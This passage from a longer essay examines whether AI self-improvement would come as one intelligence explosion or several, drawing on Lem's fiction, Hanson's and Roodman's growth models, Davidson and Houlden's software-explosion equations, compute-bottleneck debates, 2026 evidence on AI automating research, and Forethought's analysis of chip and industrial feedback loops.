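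Even if Chalmers's argument succeeds, it implies only a single long chain of improvements. Bottlenecks could divide that chain into separate explosions. If software progress stalled for lack of chips, then took off again once machines could build chip factories, historians would probably count two explosions.

### Intelligence as a staircase

The idea that growing minds must pause between levels comes largely from fiction. In Stanisław Lem's *Golem XIV*, the American military builds a series of ever more powerful computers to plan its strategy. The fourteenth, Golem, loses interest in war and lectures to scientists instead. Golem says that intelligence rises through zones separated by barriers, and that a mind at the top of its zone gains little from further additions. To go on, it has to rebuild itself into a different kind of mind, a change it may not survive, and those it leaves behind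 can no longer follow it. Another machine, Honest Annie, has stopped communicating with people, and Golem eventually falls silent too.

Orion's Arm, a science-fiction setting that volunteers have been writing together online since 2000, turns Lem's zones into a formal ranking. It ranks minds by how many of six singularities they have passed and calls the ranks toposophic levels, after Lem's word for the study of possible minds. Minds at the higher levels need brains the size of moons, then planets, then stars. The volunteers chose the six levels and the brain sizes to suit their setting. They did not base them on theory or measurement, so neither is evidence about real minds.

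One testable claim is that improvement within one design follows an S-curve, slow at first, then fast, then flat as the design approaches its ceiling, and that a new design starts another S-curve with a higher ceiling. Chalmers considers a similar idea as an objection to his own argument, that a designer who makes only small changes may reach a local maximum, where every small change makes the system worse. He thinks this is less likely for minds, because they can vary in so many ways that some path upwards will usually remain. Designers can also spot a promising design some distance away and build it directly, which he calls hill-leaping. He allows that some kinds of mind might be out of reach by either method.

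The history of technology only partly supports the claim. In the comments on Ben Garfinkel's 2020 essay *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, one participant argued that most industries grow fast, level off and often decline. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that chips, batteries, farming and manufacturing had improved fairly continuously for decades. Both could be right, because S-curves add up to nearly smooth exponential growth if each new design has a ceiling ten times higher than the last and arrives just as the old one flattens. Thirty years of computer chess ratings also show no obvious steps, although programmers changed their methods many times.

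So an overall trend can't settle the matter. A proper test would hold the design and the inputs fixed, wait to see whether improvement levels off, and then check whether a new design starts it again. Even a positive result would fall far short of confirming Lem's staircase, because it would not show that another design always exists or that minds above a barrier are incomprehensible from below. Incomprehensibility depends on whether more thinking changes the quality of a mind, which is a separate question. And if each new design arrived promptly, people would see one continuous rise rather than distinct explosions.

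### Growth modes in economic history

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised until 2000), the economist Robin Hanson modelled world output over the last two million years to look for a series of jumps in growth. His 54 data points came mostly from the economic historian Brad De Long, who had calculated output from population estimates. This works because people lived close to subsistence for most of history, so total output roughly tracked population. For the period before 10,000 BC, Hanson substituted newer population figures, partly from genetics, that start with about ten thousand people two million years ago.

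Hanson treated the economy as a combination of modes, each growing exponentially at its own fixed rate. If the older mode produces x and the newer one y, total output is

C = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

The number a sets how abruptly one mode replaces the other. With a equal to 1, the outputs simply add up. With a very large a, the economy switches at once to whichever mode produces more, and with a close to 0 the change is very gradual. The best fit had three modes:

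| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Growth in world output due to the mode | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | About 480-fold | No earlier economy |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | About 190-fold | About 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | Over 590-fold by 2000 | About 140 times |

Farming replaced hunting quickly (a = 2.4), which makes sense if the two competed for land and labour. Industry took over very gradually (a = 0.094), perhaps because better machines helped farmers and better farms freed workers for factories. Hanson suggested that a new growth mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology.

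Hanson then asked what would follow if a fourth mode brought a similar speed-up. He added a comparison from before the human economy, when the largest animal brains doubled in size about every 34 million years. The hunting economy grew some 150 times faster than that. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by each of the three speed-ups gives a new doubling time of between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. The timing of the next mode is much less certain. If industry had lasted for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996, while other ways of counting gave dates between 2067 and 2120. Hanson mentioned that a new mode could come from computers replacing most human labour. In the abstract of his December 2000 version, he wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, with a doubling time of days, not years.

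Hanson's estimate is only weakly supported, because it rests on two transitions between economies and one comparison with animal brains, which are not a form of output. It also depends on the choice of model. His other model, a sum of four exponentials, fit the data almost as well, with an average error of 1.8 percent against 1.7 for the three-mode model, and gave a next doubling time of anywhere from 18 days to four years. When he used only data up to 1900, the four-exponential model forecast a 35-fold rise in output over the twentieth century, and the three-mode model forecast a 22-fold rise. The actual rise was 37-fold.

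The 6.3-year doubling time also comes from the fitted curve. World output was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote, and he attributed the difference to the transition to industry still being under way. Measured by actual growth rates, the step from farming to industry was smaller. Hanson's *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* put the increase at about 60-fold by 2004. The doubling time has not moved towards 6.3 years since then. By Roodman's figures, output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019.

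### The ancient data, and the single-curve alternative

All of this relies on figures for ancient populations that nobody counted. Garfinkel found that some widely used estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC seem to come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. De Long's series, and therefore Hanson's, shares many of its sources with those estimates. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who compiled much of the population data, acknowledged that they had occasionally pulled numbers out of the sky.

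Garfinkel was mainly criticising the rival view that growth has always followed a single accelerating curve. The economist Michael Kremer gave the classic version of this view in 1993, using population figures that went back a million years. More people have more ideas, and everyone can use an idea once someone has had it, so the growth rate rises in proportion to population. On such a curve, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Yudkowsky's halving series has the same form, with computers in place of people, and both reach infinity on a definite date. In 1960, the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues calculated that date for world population, apparently half-jokingly, as Friday 13 November 2026. That date is now a few weeks away, but population growth has slowed by about half since its peak in 1968.

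Roodman's version used world output from 10,000 BC to 2019 and allowed for random shocks such as plagues and wars. A simple example shows why output accelerates in models like his. If workers, factories and skills double, output doubles. If technology doubles too, output quadruples, leaving four times as much to invest. In the next round, all the inputs can triple, which multiplies output by nine. In the fitted model, output becomes infinite in 2047, give or take 16 years. Since Roodman does not believe in infinite output, he takes the result as a sign that the model stops working at some point and that growth may be unstable. When he added natural resources that the economy could use up, output in his simulation rose steeply and then collapsed.

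The single curve fits most of the record well, but it fits poorly around the industrial revolution and since 1990, the periods that matter most here. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than about 90 percent of the paths Roodman simulated from the data before each date, which suggests that the industrial revolution was a break with the past. Every data point since 1990 has been low relative to the simulated paths. An analysis for Open Philanthropy, the funder Roodman worked for, attributes the modern slowdown to falling birth rates, because richer societies stopped turning extra output into extra people and so lost one part of the feedback loop. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* notes that this might change if machine intelligence could substitute for human labour.

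Christiano, replying to Garfinkel, defended the single curve. He thought three exponentials fitted the period after 1500 terribly, even though they have more adjustable numbers and so ought to fit better. Garfinkel answered that figures for that period are also guesses for most of the world, and that the arrival of American crops such as potatoes and maize may have caused a one-off surge. He considers a single transition around the industrial revolution at least as consistent with the evidence as a long accelerating trend. The data are too poor to decide between the two views.

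If growth follows a single curve, farming and industry were small fluctuations along it and there is one explosion to come. Of the two views, only Hanson's modes suggest a series. Even then, the analogy with minds is loose, since farming and industry changed how people worked, what tools they had and how ideas spread, but neither depended on people having larger brains.

Hanson's own estimates also suggest that a long series is unlikely. He thought a new mode would reach fundamental physical limits within a few decades at most, and that it was unclear how many faster modes could follow before then. If energy use grew as fast as economic output, and both doubled every two weeks, humanity would go from its present power supply to the Sun's total power in 44 doublings, or less than two years.

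## What drives a software explosion, and what ends it?

In a software explosion, AI systems would improve only the programs that run on existing chips, so it would need no new factories or power stations. Eth and Davidson (2025) argued in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that once AI automates AI research, the feedback from better AI to faster research could outpace the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Davidson and Houlden (2025) built a simple model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* of how fast such an explosion would run and where it would stop.

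The model starts when an AI company can hand all of its AI research to AI. Davidson and Houlden suppose that 30 AI systems replace each human researcher, each as able as the human and thinking 30 times as fast. That gives the company 900 times as much research labour. They also assume that from then on the company gets no more chips, and that nobody stops the work to check that it is safe or legal.

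### The equations

Three equations describe the loop:

dS/dt = a × R^λ × S^(1−β)

R = (b × L)^α × (c × C)^(1−α)

L = d × S

The symbols mean the following:

- S is the level of AI software, and dS/dt is the speed at which it improves. Software doubles when an improvement is worth as much as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same chips.
- L is cognitive labour, the thinking that goes into research. It rises in step with S because AI now does the thinking.
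- C is computing power for experiments, which stays constant.
- R is total research input, a mixture of labour and experiments.
- α is the weight of labour in that mixture. At the paper's middle value of 0.5, doubling the labour raises R by a factor of 1.4.
- λ allows for duplicated effort. If it is below 1, ten teams working side by side achieve less than ten times as much as one.
- β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as software gets better.
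- a, b, c and d are constants that together set the starting pace.

Putting the second and third equations into the first, and dividing by S, gives the growth rate of software:

growth rate = constant × S^(λα − β)

When S doubles, the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(λα − β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β − λα) times as long as the last. Better software speeds up research through λα and leaves harder problems behind through β. Davidson and Houlden write p for λα and r for λα/β, which turns the rule into

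next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

If r is exactly 1, the exponent is zero and every doubling takes equally long. If r is above 1, the exponent is negative and the doublings get shorter. If r is below 1, they get longer.

We can also estimate the ratio r from history. If the human research workforce grows at a steady rate, software progress settles at the rate where the extra labour offsets the extra difficulty. At that point, λα times the growth rate of labour equals β times the growth rate of software, so software doubles r times for each doubling of research labour. Once AI supplies the labour, each doubling of software also doubles the labour. If r is 1.2, that produces 1.2 further doublings of software, and the loop speeds up.

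Without a ceiling, any r above 1 takes software to infinity in a finite time. If p is 0.3 and r is 1.2, each doubling takes 0.966 times as long as the one before. If the first takes 11.4 days, the infinite series of doublings takes 11.4 / (1 − 0.966) days, or about 11 months. This is the halving series of Chalmers and Yudkowsky with a ratio of 0.966 instead of one half.

No program could give a pocket calculator the abilities of a human expert, so the real series of doublings has to end. Davidson and Houlden subtract the same small amount from r at every doubling, so that r reaches zero when software is as good as it can get. Acceleration stops much earlier, when r drops below 1. They chose the steady decline for convenience and say it could be badly wrong in either direction. Returns might fall sharply far from the limit because further gains need enormous experiments, or they might stay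 high until software is within a factor of ten of the limit.

### A worked example

In the paper's middle values, software doubles every 3 months before automation. Automation makes progress eight times faster, which cuts the doubling time to 11.4 days. The starting r is 1.2. With α at 0.5 and λ at 0.6, p is 0.3. Software has about 11 orders of magnitude left to improve, which the paper equates with 11 years of AI progress at recent rates. A footnote converts this at four doublings a year, giving 44 doublings.

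The published pseudocode repeats a short routine. It doubles the software and adds the current doubling time to the clock. It then multiplies the doubling time by 2^(p(1/r − 1)) and takes 1/44 of the starting value off r. After the first pass, the next doubling takes 11.0 days and r has fallen from 1.20 to 1.17. Further passes give these results:

| Doublings completed | Months elapsed | r | Next doubling (days) | Pace relative to before automation |
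|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.20 | 11.4 | 8.0 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 1.09 | 10.2 | 9.0 |
| 8 | 2.7 | 0.98 | 9.8 | 9.3 |
| 15 | 5.1 | 0.79 | 11.6 | 7.9 |
| 20 | 7.3 | 0.65 | 17 | 5.4 |
| 26 | 12.0 | 0.49 | 41 | 2.2 |
| 30 | 20.0 | 0.38 | 115 | 0.8 |

Progress peaks around the end of the third month, when software has used only 8 of its 44 doublings, and is then just 16 percent faster than on the first day. In this case nearly all of the speedup comes from the initial eightfold jump, and the feedback mainly keeps the pace from falling for a few months. After five months progress is slower than on the first day, and after twenty it is slower than before automation, although software could still double another 14 times.

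The first year brings 26 doublings of S, a 67-million-fold rise, but this equals only about three and a quarter years of overall AI progress at the recent rate. Davidson and Houlden count one doubling of training efficiency as about two doublings of software, because better training makes a model more capable as well as cheaper. They also assume that software produced half of recent AI progress and more computing power produced the other half. On this accounting, eight software doublings equal one year of overall progress.

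However, the footnote's conversion does not fit the paper's published results. It leaves room for at most 16 years of software progress, or 64 doublings, which amounts to eight years of overall progress. Yet about a fifth of the simulations fit ten or more years of overall progress into one year. Counting two software doublings for each doubling of training efficiency would remove this conflict and give the middle case room for 88 doublings. Progress would then peak in the fifth month at 10.7 times the old pace, and the first year would bring about 4.4 years of progress. The curve would still show a jump, a mild acceleration and a long slowdown.

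### How much of this is guesswork

Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with randomly drawn inputs. The initial speed-up ranged from 2 to 32 times, r from 0.4 to 3.6, and the room for better software from 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. In about 60 percent of the runs, at least three years of overall AI progress happened within one year, and in about 40 percent it happened within four months. It took three years to get from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT. Ten years of progress happened within one year in about 20 percent of the runs, and within four months in about 10 percent.

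Of the three inputs, r has the most data behind it, but even r depends on a chain of adjustments:

| Adjustment | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Training efficiency in computer vision doubled 1.4 times per doubling of researchers | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Researchers also improve models after the main training run | 4 |
| Computing for experiments would no longer grow | 3 |
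| Researchers would have no new scales of hardware to exploit | 1.7 |
| Returns will have worsened by 2030 | 1.2 |

Only the first figure comes directly from comparing research effort with results, and it concerns image recognition, not language models. The adjustments nearly triple it and then cut it by more than two-thirds. The final value is so close to 1 that lowering it by a sixth would remove the acceleration. Davidson and Houlden put the chance that progress accelerates after the initial jump at about 60 percent, but that number follows from the range they chose for r. They treated every doubling of r within the range as equally likely, and 58 percent of the range, measured in doublings, lies above 1.

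The initial speed-up rests largely on opinion. Five AI researchers estimated the effect of 900 times as much research labour, and their answers imply that software would progress about 10 times as fast. Their estimates of the separate sources of the gain imply 28 times as fast. The model's own formula gives 15, multiplying a factor of 2.8 for 30 times as many researchers by 5.5 for researchers who think 30 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden settled on 8 because weaker AI systems would already have made some of the easy gains. The estimate of how much room software has to improve is the weakest input. It combines a rough comparison between AI training and human learning with guesses about how far the human brain falls short of the best possible learner.

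If p were 0.15 instead of 0.3 and r stayed at 1.2, the uncapped series would reach infinity after 22 months instead of 11. In a July 2026 report cited in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), Phil Trammell of the research group Epoch AI argued that limits on parallel work could delay a singularity even after AI has automated research.

In one variant, the company could use some of its software gains to shorten training runs, which barely changed the results. Another variant phased in the speed-up over five years. This raised the chance of ten years of progress in one year from 17 to 32 percent, but the variant also used a higher r and more room for improvement, so the gradual start does not explain the rise. Assuming a fixed supply of chips probably makes the forecasts too slow, and assuming that people never delay the work makes them too fast.

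### Would a shortage of experiments block the loop?

AI researchers learn what works by training experimental models, which takes a lot of computing power. In a software explosion, the amount of thinking available for research would grow enormously while the chips stayed the same. Whether progress could continue depends on how well thinking can replace experiments.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs shifts when their relative price changes by 1 percent. If σ is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, but if it is below 1, the scarce input eventually caps output. Davidson and Houlden's formula for R assumes that σ is exactly 1, so every doubling of labour raises research input by the same proportion, without a cap.

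When the elasticity of substitution σ is below 1 and labour and computing matter equally at the start, the standard formula implies that unlimited growth in labour can speed up research by at most a factor of 2^(σ/(1−σ)). This limit rises steeply as σ approaches 1. It is 2 times the starting pace at 0.5, about 5 times at 0.7, about 30 times at 0.83 and about a thousand times at 0.91.

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett used this reasoning to argue against a software explosion. They cited an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing, and said that complementarity this strong would end the explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold. If AI research were like manufacturing, it could not reach even the eightfold speed-up at the start of the worked example. They said they knew of no good estimate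 for AI research itself.

The cap also depends on which input is scarcer today, so even a reliable estimate of the elasticity would not be enough to calculate it. With σ at 0.7, the cap is about 17 times if computing accounts for 30 percent of the value of extra research input, 5 times if it accounts for half, and 2.3 times if it accounts for 70 percent.

Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that factories are a poor guide. In the studies, the ratio of labour to capital typically varied by about a factor of two, whereas a software explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. The studies also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Eight AI researchers in one survey guessed that progress would be six times as fast if every colleague were as good as the best one. Estimates over longer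 periods also tend to give a higher σ, perhaps because firms gradually reorganise around whatever is plentiful, and fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise their research in days.

His other main point is that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. Sceptics answer that only experiments close in size to the largest models matter, and better algorithms do not increase the number of those. Davidson points out that the number of such experiments the world could run has fallen over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, yet algorithms kept improving. This is good evidence that progress does not strictly require full-scale experiments, but weaker evidence about a software explosion, because total computing power grew rapidly throughout that decade and would not grow at all during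 the explosion.

Davidson also thinks the caps implied by manufacturing data are implausibly low, based on conversations with researchers and on thinking through what abundant labour could do. He puts σ between 0.83 and 1. In that range, a shortage of computing might not slow progress much until after several orders of magnitude of growth. He gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute could rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

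Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ for AI research itself. They first worked out what an explosion would require for different values of σ. In the terms used above, if σ is exactly 1, λα has to exceed β, which is the same as r being above 1. If σ is above 1, the requirement loosens to λ exceeding β. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires a negative β, meaning that improvements get easier to find as software gets better. A fixed number of human researchers could then set off an explosion unaided, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

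They then looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded between 2014 and 2024 as computing got cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A heavy shift towards computing would mean that the two inputs are good substitutes. Their first analysis gave a σ of 2.58. The second measured computing by the number of near-frontier experiments it could run, to account for the growing size of the largest models. It gave −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

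These results point in opposite directions, and the data are too limited to show which is right. There were only 27 observations, one per firm per year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that every firm used a third as much for research as for training in every year. This assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, which weakens the second result in particular. A later estimate for OpenAI in 2024 suggests almost the reverse, with 90 percent of its research and development computing going to experiments and 10 percent to final training runs.

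Newer theory has not settled the matter. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, published in October 2026, separates improvements that make AI labour cheaper from improvements that let AI take over more research tasks. It leaves out, by design, bottlenecks in computing for experiments and training.

### Explosions that stall early

An explosion could also stop long before software reached its limit if AI improved only part of the research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call the result a growth spurt. The unimproved part limits progress, as in Thorstad's example of an algorithm that programmers can only partly speed up. Progress would resume if AI learned to improve the remaining part, so several spurts could follow one another, although each might be small. Some parts of the work can also improve only a little.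 For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

Better algorithms may also stop helping without more hardware. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated in 2025 that algorithmic progress was about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case in which capability equals T × min(A, T), where T is training compute and A is algorithmic efficiency. Better algorithms raise capability until A equals T. After that, capability stays at T² until more chips raise T.

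This may exaggerate the problem. Researchers expected more computing power every year, so they looked for methods that would exploit it and had little reason to look for methods that suit small training runs. AI systems working with fixed hardware would look for methods that suit small runs. Academic laboratories, which have far fewer chips than companies, already do this to some extent.

### What happened in 2026

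Cunningham and colleagues also estimated how close AI research had come to a self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress speeds up without more people or chips. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. On that index Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7. Their condition multiplies three quantities, and the product has to exceed 1:

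- The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. Both were growing about threefold a year, so the ratio is about 1. Unlike r, this measure counts computing as part of the effort.
- The response of capability to better algorithms is about 6.5, which means that multiplying efficiency by 2.7 adds 6.5 points to the index.
- The response of research effort to capability is the proportional gain in effort from one extra point. Nobody has measured this directly.

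Since 1 / (1 × 6.5) is 0.15, each point would have to raise research effort by about 15 percent. To see how far AI was from that, Cunningham and colleagues used Anthropic engineers' own estimate that AI made them four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any benefit from AI. A fourfold gain spread over those 16 points is about 9 percent per point, well below 15.

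Both numbers could easily be wrong. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold gain very likely an overestimate, and technical workers in another survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4 percent a point. Gains in individual productivity also overstate the effect on research as a whole, because research needs computing as well as labour. But one estimate puts algorithmic progress at tenfold a year instead of threefold. With everything else unchanged, that would lower the requirement to about 7 percent, so 9 percent would be enough. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback was not yet self-sustaining but seemed to be strengthening, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

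Use of AI in research has grown fast. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made better choices than humans about what to do next in a research project 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for models from 2025. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used to run coding AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. A chart from an OpenAI report, reproduced by Willison (2026), shows that the median researcher there spent almost nothing per day on coding agents in February and about $600 per day in late August.

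Most of these figures measure how much AI the companies use or how much code they write, and either can rise without speeding up progress. A researcher can spend $600 a day on agents that mostly repeat one another's work, a duplication that λ accounts for. The comparison of research choices is better evidence of ability, but it tests only one part of a researcher's job. In October 2026, David Owen and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI concluded that AI could not yet automate AI research.

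METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, tested more directly what extra AI labour achieves. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model the fastest. According to The Decoder, 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times faster. From interviews, METR estimated that each further 1 percent improvement took a person about 16 hours of work, worth $2,500, and that much of this time went on ideas that failed. It then gave six AI models the March 2026 record to start from and let each spend up to $10,000.

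The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress almost stopped once they had spent a few thousand dollars, while human contributors kept finding more. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to a robot that picks the apples within its reach and leaves the rest to people. A taller robot would reach more apples, so the next generation of models may get further. But if each generation stops this early, running more copies of it will not sustain an explosion, and the loop will depend on how much each new generation adds. The test covers a single task that people had already optimised heavily, and METR's curve for the agents comes from a single run.

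## How would chips and factories carry the growth further?

If a software explosion stalled, AI could still gain effective compute from better chips or from more of them. Forethought treats these as two more feedback loops, and estimates how strong each one is and how far it could run. Its analysis is the most concrete account so far of successive explosions, but it consists of rough estimates and scenarios, without equations like the ones for software.

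### The three loops

In the software loop, AI does the work of the researchers at AI companies. In the chip technology loop, it does the research and design work at firms such as Nvidia, which designs chips, TSMC, which manufactures them, and ASML, which builds the machines TSMC prints them with. Better technology lets the same factories make chips with more FLOP/s. In the chip production loop, AI and robots also take over the physical work, from mining the raw materials to building and running the factories, so the world makes more chips.

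Each loop has a delay between doing the work and benefiting from it. Training a new frontier model takes about three months, and adjusting a finished model takes less. After new chip technology goes into the factories, they need many months to print a useful stock of chips. Building a new factory takes years. Delays also vary within a loop. A factory can often start printing a new chip design straight away, but an advance in ASML's machines is no use until someone has built and installed the new machines.

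Forethought expects AI to automate software research first, then chip research, then chip production. Software research is entirely virtual, AI companies can collect data on their own staff doing it, and it yields results soonest. Chip research is also mostly thinking, but its tasks are more varied, workers learn the skills through apprenticeship at firms that don't build AI, and testing ideas requires physical experiments. Chip production comes last because it needs capable robots, and robotics has progressed slowly. Even if AI automated software and chip research at the same time, software would advance faster because each turn of its feedback loop takes less time.

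The earlier loops keep running when the later ones start. Forethought therefore describes a software explosion, an "AI-technology" explosion that combines software with chip technology, and a full-stack explosion that uses all three loops. Even if the software loop were too weak to accelerate by itself, the other two explosions would still be possible.

As in the software model, a loop accelerates if doubling its inputs more than doubles its output. Forethought gives these chances, setting aside regulation, war and other human obstacles:

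| Loop | Chance that it accelerates alone | Chance in combination with the earlier loops | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 50% | 50% | Doubling research has brought 0.8 to 3.5 doublings of efficiency in several fields of AI |
| Chip technology | 65% | 75% | Doubling hardware research has brought about 5 doublings of FLOP per dollar |
| Chip production | 80% | 90% | Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots |

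The percentages are judgements that Forethought calls very rough. Davidson and Houlden's model gave about 60 percent for software. The five doublings in chip technology look far above what acceleration needs, but they came from doubling every research input, including laboratories and equipment, while AI would add only thinking. Returns should also fall as chips approach physical limits. Chip production starts from a ratio of one almost by definition, so any improvement in the robots pushes it above one, unless scarce materials take ever more work to extract. This is one reason to think the case for self-improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software, a view Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill take in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*

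### How much room each loop has

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a research note published for feedback, estimates how many orders of magnitude of effective compute each loop could add:

| Source of growth | Orders of magnitude | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Better software | 12 | 12 |
| Better chips | 6 | 18 |
| More chips, with energy collected on Earth | 5 | 23 |
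| More chips, with all the Sun's energy | 9 more | 32 |

The software estimate has two parts. The first 5 orders of magnitude would close the gap between the 10^29 FLOP that Forethought supposes for training the first expert-level AI and the 10^24 FLOP of human learning. Forethought adds another 4 to 10 because AI could learn more efficiently than humans do. People spend little of their lives on focused study, learn much of what they know from poor material, and have to coordinate through language, and evolution found the brain's design by blind search. The total is 9 to 15 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 12. Forethought's companion paper on the three loops gives 13 in the summary and 12 in the body, but this difference is trivial relative to the range.

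The figure of 10^29 FLOP matters more. In March 2025, before OpenAI had released a GPT-6, Forethought calculated it for a hypothetical version by assuming that GPT-6's training compute would exceed GPT-4's by the same ratio as GPT-4's exceeded GPT-2's. Sharma's estimate for the largest training runs of 2026 is 3 × 10^26 FLOP, some 300 times smaller. If an AI reached the level of top experts with a run of that size, it would be only 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning, and the room for better software would shrink from 12 orders of magnitude to about 9.5.

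Forethought starts from a chip efficiency of 10^13 FLOP/J today. The Landauer limit allows about 3 × 10^20 bit erasures per joule at room temperature, and an operation on 8-bit numbers erases roughly ten bits, so ordinary computing could reach 3 × 10^19 FLOP/J. That is 6.5 orders of magnitude above today's efficiency, which Forethought rounds down to 6. Epoch AI estimates that chips of the present kind can achieve only about 2 of these, and the rest would require another kind of hardware. Starting from Sharma's more cautious 10^12 FLOP/J would add one order of magnitude of room for improvement.

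The estimate for chip production is an estimate of how much energy chips could use. AI chips used between 0.1 and 0.3 percent of the world's electricity when Forethought wrote, and it supposes that their share could rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could raise the energy supply about 3,000-fold, from humanity's 2 × 10^13 W to 6 × 10^16 W, which is about a third of all the sunlight that reaches Earth. Multiplying the two increases gives 300,000, or 5.5 orders of magnitude, again rounded down. Collecting sunlight in space would multiply the supply by another billion, and the Sun's full output is some six billion times the 6 × 10^16 W from solar power on Earth. Without the rounding, the grand total would be nearly 34 orders of magnitude instead of 32.

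The Sun's output and the Landauer limit come from physics, but the hundredfold rise in AI's share of electricity is an assumption about what people would accept, and the twelve orders of magnitude from software, the largest entry in the table, are mostly guesswork. By Forethought's estimates, software could add the equivalent of about four jumps in capability like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3, chip technology about two, and chip production about two to five.

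### The bumpy scenario

Forethought sketches three ways the loops could follow one another. In the "bumpy" scenario, a rapid software explosion slows down after about three orders of magnitude, or one GPT-sized jump. The remaining nine of software's twelve orders of magnitude would be too hard to reach quickly. Further growth would then depend on chip technology and chip production. It would start somewhat slowly because both involve long delays, but would eventually become extremely fast and go much further than the software explosion did. Forethought thinks the theoretical ceiling could conceivably be a doubling of effective compute every day or so, about a hundred times the recent pace.

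In the "gradual" scenario, the software and chip technology feedback loops are too weak to accelerate progress, so it continues at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 until the full-stack loop speeds up. In the "rapid" scenario, software improves by six or more orders of magnitude within months, and the resulting AI finds ways to shorten the delays in chip research and factory building. The later loops then start to drive progress before software has noticeably slowed.

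The same three loops produce separate explosions only in the bumpy scenario. In the rapid one, they would merge into a single rise. The difference depends on whether software progress slows before AI has learned to build factories quickly. Forethought finds all three scenarios fairly plausible but gives no probabilities, and it offers no calculation to show why software should stall after three orders of magnitude in particular. The long delays are better supported. The length of the lull would depend mainly on how fast robots and factories could multiply.

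### Three stages of an industrial explosion

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) argues that an industrial explosion would start after the intelligence explosion, because physical work is harder to automate, and would run more slowly at first. Once someone has trained a capable AI, they can run millions of copies of it, but even after the first perfect robot was built, manufacturing millions of them would take years. Robot technology also improves more slowly. Its efficiency doubles perhaps every one to four years, while the efficiency of AI algorithms doubles in a year or less.

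The first stage needs no new robots because people would do the physical work under AI direction. For example, an AI could watch each worker through a phone camera and give advice. Forethought estimates that output could rise about tenfold by multiplying three gains. Bringing workers closer to the best in their trade might double output, running firms better might triple it, and moving office workers who had lost their jobs into manual work might double it again. After that, the limits of human bodies would stop the gains.

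In the second stage, robots and other machines do all the physical work, including making more machines. No single robot would copy itself. A network of factories would do so collectively, each producing parts for the others. The last doubling of the world's robots took six years. Forethought uses two methods to estimate how long a self-copying network would need with present technology:

- American manufacturing produces value each year worth about half of its physical capital, which suggests a doubling time of two years. Superhuman management might cut that by a factor of two to four.
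- A humanoid robot that cost $100,000 and worked day and night at twice the average worker's pace would earn $240,000 a year, enough to pay for itself in five months. Having to build new factories instead of renting space in old ones stretches this to between one and two years, and cheap AI labour in the robot's own production might halve it.

Both point to roughly a year, although in one place Forethought writes of "a few years".

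The growth rate would then rise as robots got cheaper to make. Across the economy, costs have halved with about every three doublings of output, and Forethought expects robots to need between one and five. If the number of robots took a year to double at first, and the doubling time halved after every three doublings, the first three would take three years, the next three a year and a half, and so on. Twelve doublings would take 5.6 years and multiply the number of robots by 4,096, and the thirteenth would take 23 days. This is Yudkowsky's halving series again, but with three doublings before each halving instead of one.

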